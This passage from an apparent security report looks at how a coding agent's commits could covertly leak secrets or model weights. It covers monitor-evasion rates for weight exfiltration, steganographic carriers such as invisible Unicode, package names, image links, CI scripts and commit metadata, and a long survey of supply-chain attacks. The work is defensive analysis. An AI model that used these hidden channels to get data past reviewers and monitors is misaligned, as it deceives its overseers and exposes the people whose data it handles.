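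In 2024, Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed limiting how much data can be uploaded from data centres. He gave about a 60% chance that these limits, together with serious work on compressing the model's outputs, would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL3 protections* in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would create unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected.

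A company cannot set the limit below what it has to send its customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 follow-up to Greenblatt's post, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte. On those figures, a limit high enough for all the text would also let a copy of the weights out in about a day, so the follow-up proposes compressing the text first. But Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that attackers could also compress the weights, by up to 16 times with little loss of quality, which would cut Karvonen's 2,000 days to as few as 125.

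*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining volume limits with other measures, such as matching every message that leaves the server to an incoming request. A compromised server could still hide data in the wording of its replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a monitor that reruns requests on a trusted machine and looks for suspicious differences. The monitor caught the less informed of two simulated attackers on all four models tested. The better informed attacker could avoid detection for 250 replies by leaking only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of one).

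Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates may sufficiently slow the theft of model weights but "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets". At 0.03 bits per token, leaking two terabytes of weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500, roughly the length of a long article.

### Measured rates in program text

The number of versions of a real commit that a reviewer would accept is hard to measure. The closest published figures come from software watermarking, which hides an identifier in code to show who owns it or which model wrote it. Like a disguised leak, a watermark depends on choices that do not affect what the program does. Its designers usually report how many bits fit and how many survive edits to the code.

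*SrcMarker*, the system in *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (2023), stores two to eight bits in a function, and its accuracy falls as it stores more. At four bits, it reads 97.3% of the bits correctly from untouched code but only 62.7% after somebody renames every variable, according to figures quoted in *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (Mohamed, Fathy and colleagues, 2026). Random guessing would get 50% right. If errors are independent and equally likely for zeros and ones, the channel capacity formula gives about 3.3 usable bits per function before the renaming and 0.2 after it.

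Later systems hold more data. *CLASP* (2025) reports that three other methods gave almost random results beyond eight bits, while its own remained reliable at 32. However, CLASP reads the watermark by comparing the code with an unmarked version, and without one its results are also close to random.

In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) measured the capacity of whole Python files. The shortest group of files had room for about 35 bits in 42 lines on average, and programs written by GPT-4.1 had room for 92 bits in 109 lines, both a little less than one bit per line. The longest files, at 463 lines, held less than half a bit per line.

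Choi and colleagues stored an identifier of only 24 bits in this space and used the rest for error correction. Reformatting the code did not damage the identifier, because their watermark does not depend on layout. Renaming variables did much more damage in short files. With the lightest error correction, the detector recovered the identifier from 98.4% of short files after four variables were renamed, but from only 1.6% after eight. In the longest files, it still succeeded almost every time.

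Rewriting by another language model was the most effective way to remove the watermark. When Choi and colleagues asked four capable models to refactor the files without changing their behaviour, the identifier survived in 0% to 1.6% of cases. It survived in 32.8% after rewriting by the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which often left parts of the code unchanged. These percentages count only complete identifiers, so some individual bits may have survived more often.

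Mohamed and colleagues studied a watermark that stores data in the arrangement of a project's files. Nine of the ten Python repositories could hold between 249 and 2,166 bits, and the tenth could hold none. Capacity depended more on a repository's structure than on its size. Home Assistant, with 9,847 code files, could hold slightly less than Airflow, with 698. Reformatting, deleting comments and renaming local variables caused no errors in reading the watermark, since none of these moves a file. But storing 64 bits meant moving between 26 and 44 files on average and correcting references in up to 81 others, which would look very odd in a date fix.

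### Measured rates in compiled programs

Compiled programs, or binaries, can hold more in total because they are much larger. Mohamed and colleagues cite a reported capacity of 382 to 21,326 bits per binary for a system called SoftMark. The best-known older measurement is from El-Khalil and Keromytis (2004), whose tool Hydan could hide one bit in every 110 bits of machine code. A program with 158 kilobytes of code had room for 11,766 bits, enough for 45 encryption keys.

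That figure does not account for the risk of detection. Compilers use some instructions much more often than others, so unusual proportions could reveal hidden data. El-Khalil and Keromytis calculated how much Hydan could hide without disturbing the usual proportions. Hiding one bit this way took 1.24 kilobytes of code on Windows XP and 66 kilobytes on the operating system OpenBSD. At those rates, 158 kilobytes of code would hold about 127 bits on Windows XP or about two on OpenBSD.

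*Steganalysis of Hydan* (Blasco, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2009) confirmed that the full rate is easy to detect. Its test, which compared the programs' instructions, correctly classified all 1,063 untouched programs and all 2,126 programs that carried hidden data. The marked programs were filled to 40% or 80% of capacity, so the test may be less accurate on a program that hides only a short key. Removing the data is easier than detecting it. El-Khalil and Keromytis acknowledged that anyone could overwrite everything Hydan might have hidden without harming the program. Rebuilding a program from its source also removes anything hidden in the old binary.

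### Why a working agent might achieve more or less

These figures don't estimate how much a coding agent would leak. Watermarking software can alter a whole file or project, whereas the date fix changes a few lines in two files. Most watermarks also don't have to get past a suspicious reviewer, and Hydan's figures show how much that requirement can reduce capacity. The measurements come from purpose-built programs with matching decoders, so they don't show whether a language model could reliably encode a password while fixing a bug, or whether it would try.

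Other differences could make the true figure higher. Choi and colleagues used space for 92 bits to store 24 so that their watermark could survive attempts to remove it, but a leaked password only has to last until someone copies the page. Each watermark also uses only the kinds of choice its designers selected, while a commit contains many others, including the wording of its message.

This uncertainty matters little for the largest and smallest secrets. Choi and colleagues found room for 92 bits in an average GPT-4.1 file. At that capacity, the one-megabyte customer table would need about 87,000 files, and even with ten times that capacity it would be far too big for a bug fix. The 79-bit password would fit in one file, or in nine if each file held only a tenth as much.

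## Which parts of a commit can carry data?

A commit can contain code, file names, dependency lists, documentation, build instructions, images and test data. Git also attaches a message, an author and a timestamp. Suppose the agent's date fix also adds a test, a new package for handling time zones and a screenshot for the manual. The agent makes choices in each of these additions, which different people and machines will read.

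These parts leak data in different ways. A password in a comment leaks as soon as an outsider reads it. A dependency list makes a connected machine request packages by name, and the request reveals information to an outsider. A build script, like the crash reporter in the earlier example, leaks data only when a machine runs it.

Much of the public evidence comes from attackers and researchers who hid code in a repository. Their success shows that reviewers can miss hidden code, but it is weaker evidence about leaks, because they were bringing material into a repository rather than getting data, such as a stolen password, out.

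Metere, who designed a filter for the messages that agents send, lists ways those messages can carry hidden data. Some use the content of a message, such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, spacing, the order of fields and the choice of words. Others use how it is sent, such as its timing and size. To test the filter, Metere built fifteen working examples in text, images and sound, so these methods work at least in the laboratory. Most of the text methods could also be used in a commit.

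### Source text and comments

Names, comments, layout and the order of independent steps can all carry data, because programmers can change them without changing what a program does. Reviewers can read the data, and so can anyone else if the commit is public. Developers have often committed passwords in plain text by mistake, which is why code hosts run secret scanning. Automatic formatters are the usual tool for standardizing layout. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) recommends running one before review, because it exposes tricks such as text indented so far that some editors don't show it.

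Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible control characters that set the direction of text. Documents that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew need them. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that these characters can make a source file look different to a reviewer than to a compiler. Most programming languages allow them in comments and quoted text, where the compiler ignores them but the editor applies them and rearranges the line on the screen.

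In one example, the reviewer sees a check that should stop ordinary users from getting an administrator's message, but the compiler treats the check as part of a comment, so the program shows everyone the message. In another, a function that should subtract money from a bank account stops before subtracting it. Boucher and Anderson produced working examples in twelve languages, including Python, JavaScript, Java and C.

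These examples hid program logic and carried no stolen data. They matter for leaks because a reviewer who cannot see the characters cannot check them for a message.

Boucher and Anderson warned nineteen companies and organisations before publishing, and nine promised a fix. Rust's developers made its compiler reject the control characters, and GCC's developers added a warning to their widely used C compiler that is on by default. The LLVM project put a check in a separate tool to avoid slowing its compiler. The Java team said code editors should handle the problem. Among code hosts, Bitbucket and GitLab made the characters visible. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a banner on affected files, which users may ignore if they added the characters on purpose.

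Boucher and Anderson preferred a compiler rule that bans a change in text direction unless it ends within the same comment or quoted string. This would protect the surrounding code and leave legitimate Arabic and Hebrew text intact. Companies can apply the same rule in CI without waiting for compilers to adopt it.

GitHub also searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for direction changes that were never closed. It found 7,444, of which 98.8% were false alarms, many probably caused by faulty developer tools. The rest used similar techniques, for example to make JavaScript hard to read, which is not necessarily malicious. The search covered only this pattern, so it could not have found data hidden in other invisible characters.

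Attackers have since used invisible characters on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* reports that the security company Aikido found at least 151 repositories compromised in one week of March 2026. The attackers hid malicious code in invisible characters and apparently used language models to write convincing commits around it.

GitHub (2025) extended its warning to all hidden Unicode text, which it said could be interpreted differently from how it looks, "especially by AI". A developer can face the same problem before anything is committed. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a survey of risks in coding harnesses, points out that someone who approves an agent's command may be approving a different command from the one displayed.

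Visible characters that look alike can get past a warning about hidden characters. According to *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), a contributor to the download tool curl tested the project by replacing one letter of a web address with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet, and neither the reviewers nor the CI jobs detected the change. A CI job now rejects every character outside the basic English set, except for a short list of permitted characters and files. This is easy for curl, whose files contain almost no other characters, but a project with documentation in Japanese would need many exceptions.

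Character checks and formatters don't restrict the choice of words and names, so data encoded in ordinary English comments would get past all of them.

### File and folder names

An agent that adds a file must choose its name and location. Anyone who can list the repository's contents can read the name without opening the file. The name or folder can also determine whether build and test tools load the file automatically.

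Coding agents have already used folder names as messages. The watermark that Mohamed and colleagues studied shows that the arrangement of files can hold hundreds of bits, though this takes a conspicuous amount of rearranging. Attackers have also used file names to deceive people. Boucher and Anderson mention emailed malware whose file names contained characters that control text direction, which made a program look like a harmless document.

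Reviewers see new file names in a pull request, and a two-file date fix that creates a dozen folders would look odd. Automatic checks are weaker at catching data in file names. Formatters normally change only a file's contents, and a secret scanner built to search contents may not check names.

### Dependency lists

A dependency list contains the names and usually the versions of other people's packages. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of packages in the npm registry at about 4.27 million. If a reviewer would accept any of them, the choice of one package could convey about 22 bits. A reviewer who expects a time-zone package might accept only 16 of them, which lowers the limit to four bits.

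The main reader of the package list is a package manager, a program that downloads the packages, usually on a machine with network access. It has to send each package's name to a registry, so whoever runs the registry learns the name and the machine's network address, even if no such package exists. A request for a common package reveals little, but an internal name might reveal an unannounced product. If an agent put secret data into a name, the request would send that data to the registry.

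Many companies keep their own packages in a private registry. According to SLSA (2024), a project that develops software supply chain standards, builds usually look in the private registry first and go elsewhere only if they don't find the name there. If an agent misspells an internal package's name, the build may therefore send the misspelled name to a public registry.

In February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan published research showing how an outsider could exploit internal package names. According to Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021), he found the names in code that Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies had published. He then uploaded packages with the same names and higher version numbers to the public registries, and many companies' systems installed them as updates. Willison (2021) explains that this could happen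 with pip, Python's installer, because one of its settings makes it check both the public and the private registry and install the highest version.

Birsan worked within the companies' reward schemes for reporting security flaws, and his packages only reported back that they had run. They ran inside the networks of 35 major technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft sounds the alarm over new 'dependency confusion' attack technique*, and earned him more than $130,000. The technique, now called dependency confusion, began with a real but minor leak. The companies had published the package names themselves, and Naked Security notes that such names don't need to be secret. The more serious problem was that outside code could then run on internal machines and connect outwards.

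CNCF's attack catalogue entry *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* attributes the problem to the configuration of package managers, which companies had to correct for each repository or build. Registries have made this easier. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommends scopes, which are name prefixes under which only the owning organisation can publish. Microsoft (2021) changed its private registry service to block outside versions by default. Naked Security advises listing the exact version and cryptographic fingerprint of each package.

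These measures control which code a company installs. To keep names from leaking, the company has to allow its build machines to contact only the private registry and prevent that registry from forwarding unknown names to a public one.

Dependency lists are harder to review when a language model writes them, because models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for somebody to install the package, a technique called slopsquatting. A 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist.

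*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In nearly 200,000 answers, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8% and no longer stood out. Every model had a higher rate of invented packages in Python than in JavaScript.

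This is hard to measure. Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct code as wrong when a package has different names in the registry and in the program. The November 2026 version checked each name twice against the live registries. It found 104 names that all five models had invented, 54 of which differ from a real package's name by one character.

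Few people seem to take advantage of these mistakes so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left a list of the shared names public during that time. People registered the listed names no more often than the others, but the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had earlier belonged to malware the registries found and removed.

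The study tested models that answered from memory, and Churilov notes that agents able to look packages up might avoid the problem. An agent without network access can't do that unless its sandbox contains a copy of the registry's index. Models invent package names by mistake so often that a nonexistent package is poor evidence of a hidden message. Rejecting every name that isn't on an approved list removes the need to decide whether a name is a mistake or a message.

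Checks for look-alike names also flag harmless packages. Li and colleagues report that one earlier detector cut the share of harmless packages it wrongly flagged from 80% to 28% by examining details such as who maintains them. Their own tool also compares the contents of the two packages with similar names. It looks for malicious packages, so it would not detect data encoded in the choice between two harmless ones.

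### Links and images in documentation

A web address can contain a lot of text after the site's name, including data, and few reviewers read it to the end. An ordinary link sends that data to the site's server only when someone follows it. An image can send it without a click, because a documentation file usually contains only the image's address, and some viewers fetch the image automatically when they display the page.

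Automatic image fetching matters most in a private repository. Outsiders can't open the page, but when a colleague opens it, the colleague's viewer may send outsiders the image request. In a public repository, outsiders can read the image address themselves. Researchers demonstrated a leak through images in an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat called CamoLeak. A viewer that loads only images stored in the repository makes no such request.

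Attackers have mostly used ordinary links to deliver malware. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes copies of other people's projects in which the only change was a link to an archive file, placed in the readme, the page that introduces a project. GitHub took about six weeks to remove the first two copies that Orchid reported. Reviewers can overlook a bad link even in a careful project, as the altered letter in curl's web address shows. A CI job can compare the sites in new links with an approved list, but the rest of the address can still carry data to a permitted site.

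### Build scripts and CI configuration

Build scripts contain the commands that turn source code into a finished program. CI configuration determines which commands run on a proposed change, when, and with which secrets. Both can contain almost any command, so they have plenty of room for hidden data. The greater danger is what they do when they run, often on a machine that has secrets.

Packages can include scripts. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how npm worked before version 12 restricted installation scripts. These scripts ran automatically, with all of the user's permissions, before anyone used the package. Only 2.2% of packages have them, but installing the average package means implicitly trusting 79 others. Guo and colleagues found that 21% of the malware in their collection was in places that tools for analysing program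 code do not examine.

The clearest record of real theft involves CI configuration and scripts. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* describes a campaign that Aikido reported in November 2026. Attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, with a title that suggested a documentation note, to find out which projects they could change. They then altered the CI configuration or an installation script in those projects. At least 1,835 repositories ran the malicious code and lost credentials. The attackers then reversed their changes and deleted the logs, sometimes within a minute. In the earlier Codecov attack, a modified script also sent CI secrets to an outsider.

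The date fix doesn't need to change the CI configuration, so a reviewer has good reason to question any such change. A project can require a particular person to approve edits to CI configuration files, and GitHub's approval step for agents' pull requests stops new code from running until someone approves it. Neither control works against an attacker who has stolen an account with permission to bypass it.

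### Binary and test files

Images, fonts, compiled programs and compressed archives are binary files, which people cannot read as text. A pull request page often shows only that such a file has changed. Test files are similarly hard to check even when they are text, because a good test may need long, strange or deliberately damaged input. If nobody opens the file, almost any content will pass review, so hidden data could in theory take up nearly the whole file.

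A program disguised as one of these files can run if another program executes it, but data hidden in a screenshot does nothing until somebody extracts it. Attackers added a credential stealer disguised as a font to 94 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026). The XZ Utils attackers hid part of their malicious code in test files. Both attacks used files to put malicious code into repositories, and there is no public record of an agent's test file or image leaking a secret.

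A CI job can check whether a file's contents match its type, which should catch a program disguised as a font or, in an example from *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, as a text file. It would not catch data hidden in a genuine picture. Metere doubts that any classifier can reliably tell whether media contains hidden data, and instead slightly degrades every image that lacks a trusted signature. This removed the hidden data in most of Metere's image tests, but it could only limit one channel, because removing that channel would have ruined the picture. For the booking program, it would be simpler to have a trusted tool retake the screenshot.

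### Commit metadata

A commit has a message, an author and a time, and it usually comes with a branch name and a pull request description. The messages and descriptions are free text, so an agent can word them almost as freely as comments. Colleagues read them, and so do programs that write release notes or sort incoming requests.

The author field is easy to misuse. The copy of Orchid's project included all the original commits, so it listed Orchid as a contributor. GitHub signs its Copilot agent's commits, which helps show where they came from but not whether their wording contains anything hidden. The company can limit the room for hidden data by having a trusted program set the author, time and branch name, so that the agent writes only the message.

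Text of this kind normally has to be read to have any effect, but a badly written CI job can run it as commands. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report on at least 83 posts, including pull requests, that contained hidden commands and were made to 61 public repositories. The commands could run only if a project's automation inserted the text directly into one of its own commands. The security company Radware found evidence that this had happened twice. Projects can prevent it by treating such text strictly as data and giving no secrets to the jobs that handle it.

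### The carriers side by side

In the table, a real leak is one where, outside a researcher's test, confidential data got out through the carrier. Code that attackers smuggled in counts only if it then sent data out.

| Carrier | Who or what reads it | Public evidence | Usual check | Real leak on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text and comments | Reviewers, the public, compilers, language models | Boucher and Anderson hid program logic; attackers hid malware in invisible characters | Review, secret scanning, formatters, character checks | Yes, for secrets in plain text; **none on record** for disguised ones |
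| File and folder names | Anyone who lists the files, build tools | Agents' messages in folder names; watermarks in file arrangement | Review of the file list | **None on record** for a secret |
| Dependency lists | Package managers, registry operators | Birsan's tests; invented names counted by Churilov | Approved lists, exact versions, scopes | Yes, for internal package names; **none on record** for data hidden in a request |
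| Links and images | Readers, browsers, outside servers | CamoLeak demonstration; malware links found by Orchid | Review, approved sites, no remote images | **None on record** |
| Build scripts and CI configuration | Build and CI machines | Campaign reported by TechRadar; Codecov | Designated reviewers, approval before running | Yes, for credentials |
| Binary and test files | Test programs, users' software | Disguised font reported by The Hacker News; XZ Utils | File type checks, rebuilding from source | **None on record** for data hidden in the file |
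| Commit metadata | Colleagues, the public, automation | Hidden commands described by Owen; copied authorship | Signatures, review, safe handling in CI | **None on record** for disguised data |

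## What do past supply-chain attacks show?

In a software supply-chain attack, an attacker alters a program that other people install or build into their own products. The altered code usually does its damage later, on a machine that holds something worth stealing. The crash reporter that could leak the booking company's password works in much the same way, so these attacks are the best record of what happens when code written in one place leaks data from another.

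### event-stream: malware for a single app

event-stream was a package of JavaScript tools on which 3,931 other npm packages depended. Its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 packages and had released nothing new for this one in two years. In 2018 a stranger offered to help, and Tarr handed over the right to publish new versions. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) lists what followed. The stranger made several harmless changes, then on 9 September added a small package called flatmap-stream as a dependency. A malicious version of flatmap-stream came out on 5 October, and new installations of event-stream downloaded it automatically.

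According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the malicious code targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and had no effect on most machines. When Copay's developers built a release, the code inserted more malware into the app. On customers' devices, that malware collected the account data and private keys of anyone with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent them to a server. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that several had.

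Reviewing the project on GitHub would not have revealed the attack. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* explains that the two program files there looked innocent, but the npm package had extra code in one of them. npm did not require the two copies to match. The attacker had also encrypted the malware and disguised it as test data, so even someone who examined the npm package could not easily tell what the malware was for.

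On 29 October, a developer reported that a popular programming tool was printing an unexpected warning about an outdated encryption function. Another developer traced the warning to a suspected attack on 20 November, and npm removed the package six days later, after about eight million downloads. Snyk thinks the malware would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

### SolarWinds: a clean repository and an altered build

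SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers had access to the company's systems by January 2019. That October they practised inserting code into Orion. They then put a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to take control, into the versions released between March and June 2020.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* states that the attackers never changed the source code repository. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program on the build machine that waited for a build of Orion to start, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and restored the original afterwards. The attackers added several checks to keep the build from failing, since a failure would have made developers investigate.

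The backdoor on customers' servers contacted the attackers' server, using traffic that resembled Orion's usage reports. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates the attackers hacked fewer than 100 through the backdoor. It could not affect customers who never installed the update or who ran it on a server without internet access. According to CyberScoop, the victims of the whole campaign were nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies.

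FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, uncovered the attack. Its investigation began in late November 2020 with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes, according to testimony on the website of the House Oversight Democrats. Investigators found the earliest trace of the intruders on a SolarWinds server but could find nothing wrong there. FireEye's analysts then translated more than 4,000 program files from the update back into millions of lines of readable code and found the backdoor, according to the company's account in WGBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020). By then the first infected release was almost nine months old.

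### Codecov and XZ Utils

Codecov measures how much of a program's code its tests run. Customers uploaded the results with a script that ran in their CI jobs. In January 2021, attackers changed that script using a credential extracted from a program image Codecov had made available, so the attack began with a secret left in an artifact. The altered script sent each CI job's settings, which often include passwords and tokens, to the attackers' server. Codecov had about 29,000 customers, and the press reported at the time that hundreds of networks had been breached.

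The theft went on for two months. On 1 April, a customer calculated the downloaded script's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and found that it did not match the one Codecov had published. Codecov provided the checksum so that customers could check their downloads, but few can have been doing so.

The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, planted a backdoor rather than stealing data. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the project and became one of its maintainers. The versions released in February and March 2024 contained code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux machines through their remote login service. The attackers could have used this access to steal data, but there is no confirmed case of them using the backdoor.

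The attackers behind the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor hid parts of it in test files. A build script included in the release archive but not in the public repository added these parts to the finished program. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release, while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions, but many more machines would soon have received it.

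### GitHub as the way out

Three attacks in 2025 sent stolen data through GitHub. The first, in March, altered tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made CI step that more than 23,000 repositories used to list the files in a proposed change. Attackers used a stolen token to point the step's version labels to malicious code. Projects that specified a version label, rather than an exact commit, ran that code in their next job. The code collected secrets from the CI machine's memory and printed them in the job's log.

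The attackers didn't need a server to receive these secrets, because anyone can read the CI logs of a public repository. StepSecurity, a company that monitors CI machines, noticed the attack within a day because affected jobs were downloading part of the malware from an unexpected address. Endor Labs, another security company, later counted 218 repositories that had exposed secrets, mostly tokens that expire soon after the job ends.

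This attack resembles a leak through a coding agent's commit more than the others here do. The secrets left the project in an ordinary artifact that the project itself published, and a receiver could collect them by opening a web page. If the malware had contained all its code from the start, it would have made no unexpected connection for anyone to notice.

In August, attackers injected code into a GitHub workflow belonging to Nx, a popular build tool, and published compromised packages. An installation script collected tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets from developers' machines, partly by asking AI tools installed there to search for files. It then created a public repository in each victim's GitHub account and uploaded what it had found. Users reported the attack within hours, but the script had already exposed more than 2,000 different secrets. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (Schmid,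 Gaspar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the compromised release had no provenance, a signed record of the build. Checking for that record could therefore have exposed the release.

The third attack, in September, was Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself). When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole credentials and uploaded them unencrypted to public pages on GitHub, as AlgeriaTech reports. If the credentials included an npm publishing token, it also published infected versions of that developer's packages. It reached more than 500 packages, and a developer reported it within about a day. A second wave in November infected around 800 packages and left stolen data in more than 25,000 repositories. Anyone who found those repositories could use the secrets.

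### The attacks of 2026

npm made publishing harder after Shai-Hulud. VentureBeat (2026) lists the main changes, which included compulsory two-factor login, a seven-day limit on some publishing tokens and support for "trusted publishing". With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a designated CI job, so nobody has to store a long-lived token.

On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a package with about 100 million downloads a week. According to an account quoted by Openwall (2026), they had spent two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer with a fake company workspace and online meeting, and had installed malware on the maintainer's computer, which gave them the npm credentials. UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* reports that the malicious versions gave the attackers remote control of the machines that installed them and were available for just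 under three hours. VentureBeat notes that axios had adopted new safeguards, but an old token still worked alongside them.

In May, attackers compromised packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, without stealing an npm token. Tanner Linsley, one of the maintainers, published a detailed report the same day, available as traeai's *Postmortem*. The attackers opened a pull request from a fork, and one of TanStack's CI jobs ran its code using the more privileged trigger that GitHub has since restricted. The job was supposed to have read-only access, but it shared a cache, a store of previously downloaded files, with the job that published TanStack's releases. That let the attackers leave altered files for the release job to use.

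The attackers then withdrew their changes, so the pull request looked empty, and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The release job loaded the altered files, and the malware used the job's temporary credential to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. The attackers had also given their original commit a made-up author called "claude", presumably to make it look like the work of Anthropic's coding agent.

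When somebody installed one of these packages, the malware searched for credentials to cloud services, GitHub and npm. It encrypted them, sent them through a messaging network's file-upload service, and tried to infect the victim's own packages. An outside researcher posted a full analysis about 25 minutes after the last malicious release. TanStack had no alarm of its own. Linsley attributes the quick discovery partly to luck, because the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack more conspicuous. The maintainers couldn't delete most of the malicious versions themselves, because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them.

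Linsley did not know how many people had installed the packages. An outsider reported the malicious versions within about half an hour, but new disclosures were still appearing four months later. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) described another case, in which somebody used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories from a former employee's account.

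According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket considers the TanStack attack part of Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign that has targeted npm and the Python registry PyPI since 29 April. A related worm, ChainDrop, appeared on npm on 4 August. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* traces it to the GitHub account of the person who maintains keyv, a widely used data storage package. The attackers published a malicious version of keyv through the project's own release process.

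Estimates of ChainDrop's size vary widely. The Russian report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) gives 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* counts about three times as many packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the affected packages had more than two billion installs a month. Three packages, with about 450 million downloads a week between them, account for nearly all of those installs. The monthly figure reflects how popular the packages normally are, so it is a poor guide to how many people installed a malicious version.

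Later in August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. In the Nx attack a year earlier, missing provenance could have given the attackers away, but checking provenance doesn't help when attackers control the genuine build process. By September, the Shai-Hulud malware had expanded its search for credentials to 469 locations, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

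### Comparing the attacks

The time in the table runs from the first malicious release to the first public or internal report of a problem with it. For SolarWinds and XZ Utils, it runs to the discovery of the backdoor. For Shai-Hulud, the table covers only the first wave.

| Attack | Way in | What the attackers altered | Taken or made possible | Route out | Known scale | Time until discovery | How people found it |
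|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | New maintainer | A dependency on npm | Wallet data and keys | Attackers' server | 8 million downloads; number of victims unknown | 24 days to the first warning, 46 to its cause | Unexpected warning |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Company network; exact method unknown | A source file during the build | Access to customers' networks | Attackers' server | 18,000 downloads; fewer than 100 customers hacked | Almost 9 months | Second phone on an account, then code analysis |
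| Codecov, 2021 | Credential in a program image | A CI script | CI secrets | Attackers' server | About 29,000 customers; hundreds reportedly breached | 2 months | Checksum that did not match |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Trusted contributor | The release archive | Backdoor, **no known data theft** | None used | No confirmed victims | 5 weeks | Slow logins |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Stolen token | A shared CI step | CI secrets | Public CI logs | 23,000 repositories used it; 218 exposed secrets | Less than a day | Unexpected network connection |
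| Nx, August 2025 | Weak CI workflow | npm packages | Credentials and wallets | Victims' GitHub accounts | More than 2,000 secrets | Hours | Users' reports |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Stolen credentials | npm packages | Credentials | Victims' GitHub accounts | More than 500 packages | About a day | A developer's report |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Pull request from a fork | Files in a CI cache | Credentials | Messaging network | 42 packages | About 30 minutes | An outside researcher's analysis |
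| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Maintainer's GitHub account | npm packages | Credentials | Attackers' server | 444 to more than 1,300 packages | Less than a day | Security companies' reports |

### Did stolen data leave through services the victim trusted?

In three of the eight attacks in the table that involved a theft or an intrusion, the attackers sent stolen data through a service the victim already used, as security advice often warns. All three happened in 2025 and used GitHub. In the other five, the data went to the attackers' own server or, in the TanStack case, to a messaging network that a build machine has no reason to contact.

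The SolarWinds attackers made their traffic look like the Orion software's own, but it still went to a server they controlled. A company that allowed Orion to contact only known addresses could have blocked it. The same rule would have stopped the altered Codecov script from sending anything to the attackers. It would not have stopped the Nx script on a machine where developers need GitHub for their work, because the script sent the stolen data to GitHub too.

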